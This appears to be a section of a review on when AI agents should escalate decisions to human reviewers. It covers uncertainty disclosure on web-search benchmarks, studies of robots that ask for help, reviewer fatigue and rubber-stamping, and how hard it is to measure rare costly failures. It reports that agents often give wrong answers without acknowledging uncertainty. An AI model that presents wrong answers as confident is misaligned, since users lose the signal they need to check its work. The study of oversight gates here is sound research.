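An agent can notice conflicts without following them up or acknowledging uncertainty in its answers. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90% for noticing conflicts, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. It followed up 38% of the conflicts it noticed, and acknowledged uncertainty in none of its about 52 wrong answers. On MoNaCo, whose questions require reading many documents, it acknowledged uncertainty in 14% of its wrong answers. OpenHands, an agent running on GPT-5, did so in 1.6%.

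Across agents and datasets, higher accuracy went with less disclosure of uncertainty. On BrowseComp, Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B, a small model, answered only 8% of the questions correctly and acknowledged uncertainty in 41% of its wrong answers. Some of the other figures are based on very few cases. For example, Claude Code's disclosure rate on GAIA, a third dataset, was 50% because it acknowledged uncertainty in one of its two wrong answers.

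Sun and colleagues then added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On MoNaCo, the share of wrong answers that disclosed uncertainty rose from 1.6% to 60.7% for GPT-5 and from 13.9% to 60.8% for Claude Code, so the models can express much more uncertainty than they do by default. GPT-5's accuracy also fell, from 30.1% to 23.2%.

But this measure counts only wrong answers, so an agent that added a warning to every answer would score 100% without helping the user decide which answers to check. The scores also depend on GPT-5 as a judge, which agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 72% of a sample of 50 final answers.

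The study doesn't test either trigger, and a warning in the final answer would come too late to stop a payment. The earlier finding that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it comes from usage data, which count the questions but don't show how many were needed or how many necessary ones it failed to ask.

### Does the reviewer do better?

Escalation helps only if the reviewer improves the result. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that, for agents, whether intervening now would change the outcome matters more than the probability that the run will fail. Most of these trials assume that intervening would help. In CoinRun and YRC-Bench, the expert is a program built for the test tasks. Jesson and colleagues' trial includes no doctor and assigns no penalty to withholding a recommendation.

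In Hoque and colleagues' trial, the robot with both triggers succeeded in 73% of runs on its own and in all 20 runs with a person available to help. But the people could already do the task, so situations new to the robot were usually easy for them.

Sometimes the human reviewer lacks the same evidence that the model lacks. A doctor who has seen only the records in the digits example knows no more than the model about untreated twos. If the accounts department has never handled an escrow deposit, sending it the payment costs $150 in labour and adds no knowledge. A gate that measures only the agent's uncertainty can't detect this, because it doesn't account for the reviewer's accuracy.

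The number of requests matters too. In a separate study by Hoque and colleagues, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. They stopped playing whenever a robot asked for help. In a fourth condition they had no card game and watched all three robots, deciding for themselves when to step in. SafeDAgger, like LazyDAgger, asks when it predicts that the robot and the person would act differently, but its handovers are shorter and more frequent. The averages per person were:

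| Rule for asking | Handovers | Human actions | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty or risk | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| Person decides when | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |

With both triggers, people did less work and got more done. They reported more frustration and mental effort with SafeDAgger, which repeatedly escalated in very similar situations, and when they had to watch all the robots themselves. Watching had worked well with one robot, where the person and robot together completed all 83 training runs, but people found it hard to keep track of three. The study did not remove either trigger, so it can't show which one made the difference.

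It also provides little evidence about rubber-stamping, where a reviewer approves whatever the system proposes, because a person who takes control of a robot arm has to move it, whereas someone reviewing a payment can click "approve" without reading the invoice. Each session lasted 10 to 13 minutes, too short to show whether attention fades after months of requests that turn out to be harmless.

### Rare and severe losses

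A system can succeed in every run of a small trial and still have a high failure rate. If it succeeds in 20 out of 20 runs, the calculation used earlier for clean records gives a 95% upper bound of 14% on its chance of failure. A 14% chance of failure may be acceptable for placing a ring over a cylinder, but not for making a payment that could bankrupt the company.

Comparing two gates takes far more data. Suppose one gate lets through one disaster per 10,000 actions and adding τ would halve that rate. A trial with the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 470,000 actions with each gate. It would have to let several dozen disasters happen, so nobody could run it with real payments.

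Simulations avoid real harm, but these mostly counted all failures equally. By that measure, a gate that stops ten $200 mistakes looks better than one that stops a single $10 million mistake. The robots and game agents were also reset after each failure, so the trials left out lasting damage, the main reason for treating irreversible actions differently.

In several of the trials, the researchers also created the unfamiliar cases, by moving a coin or removing a group of mothers from the training data, so these cases were common in the test. In practice they may be one payment in thousands, and of a kind nobody thought to simulate. A company could plant fake escrow requests among its real requests and count how many the gate stops. This would measure how well the gate detects that kind of request, but not how often real ones arrive or how much the company would lose to them.
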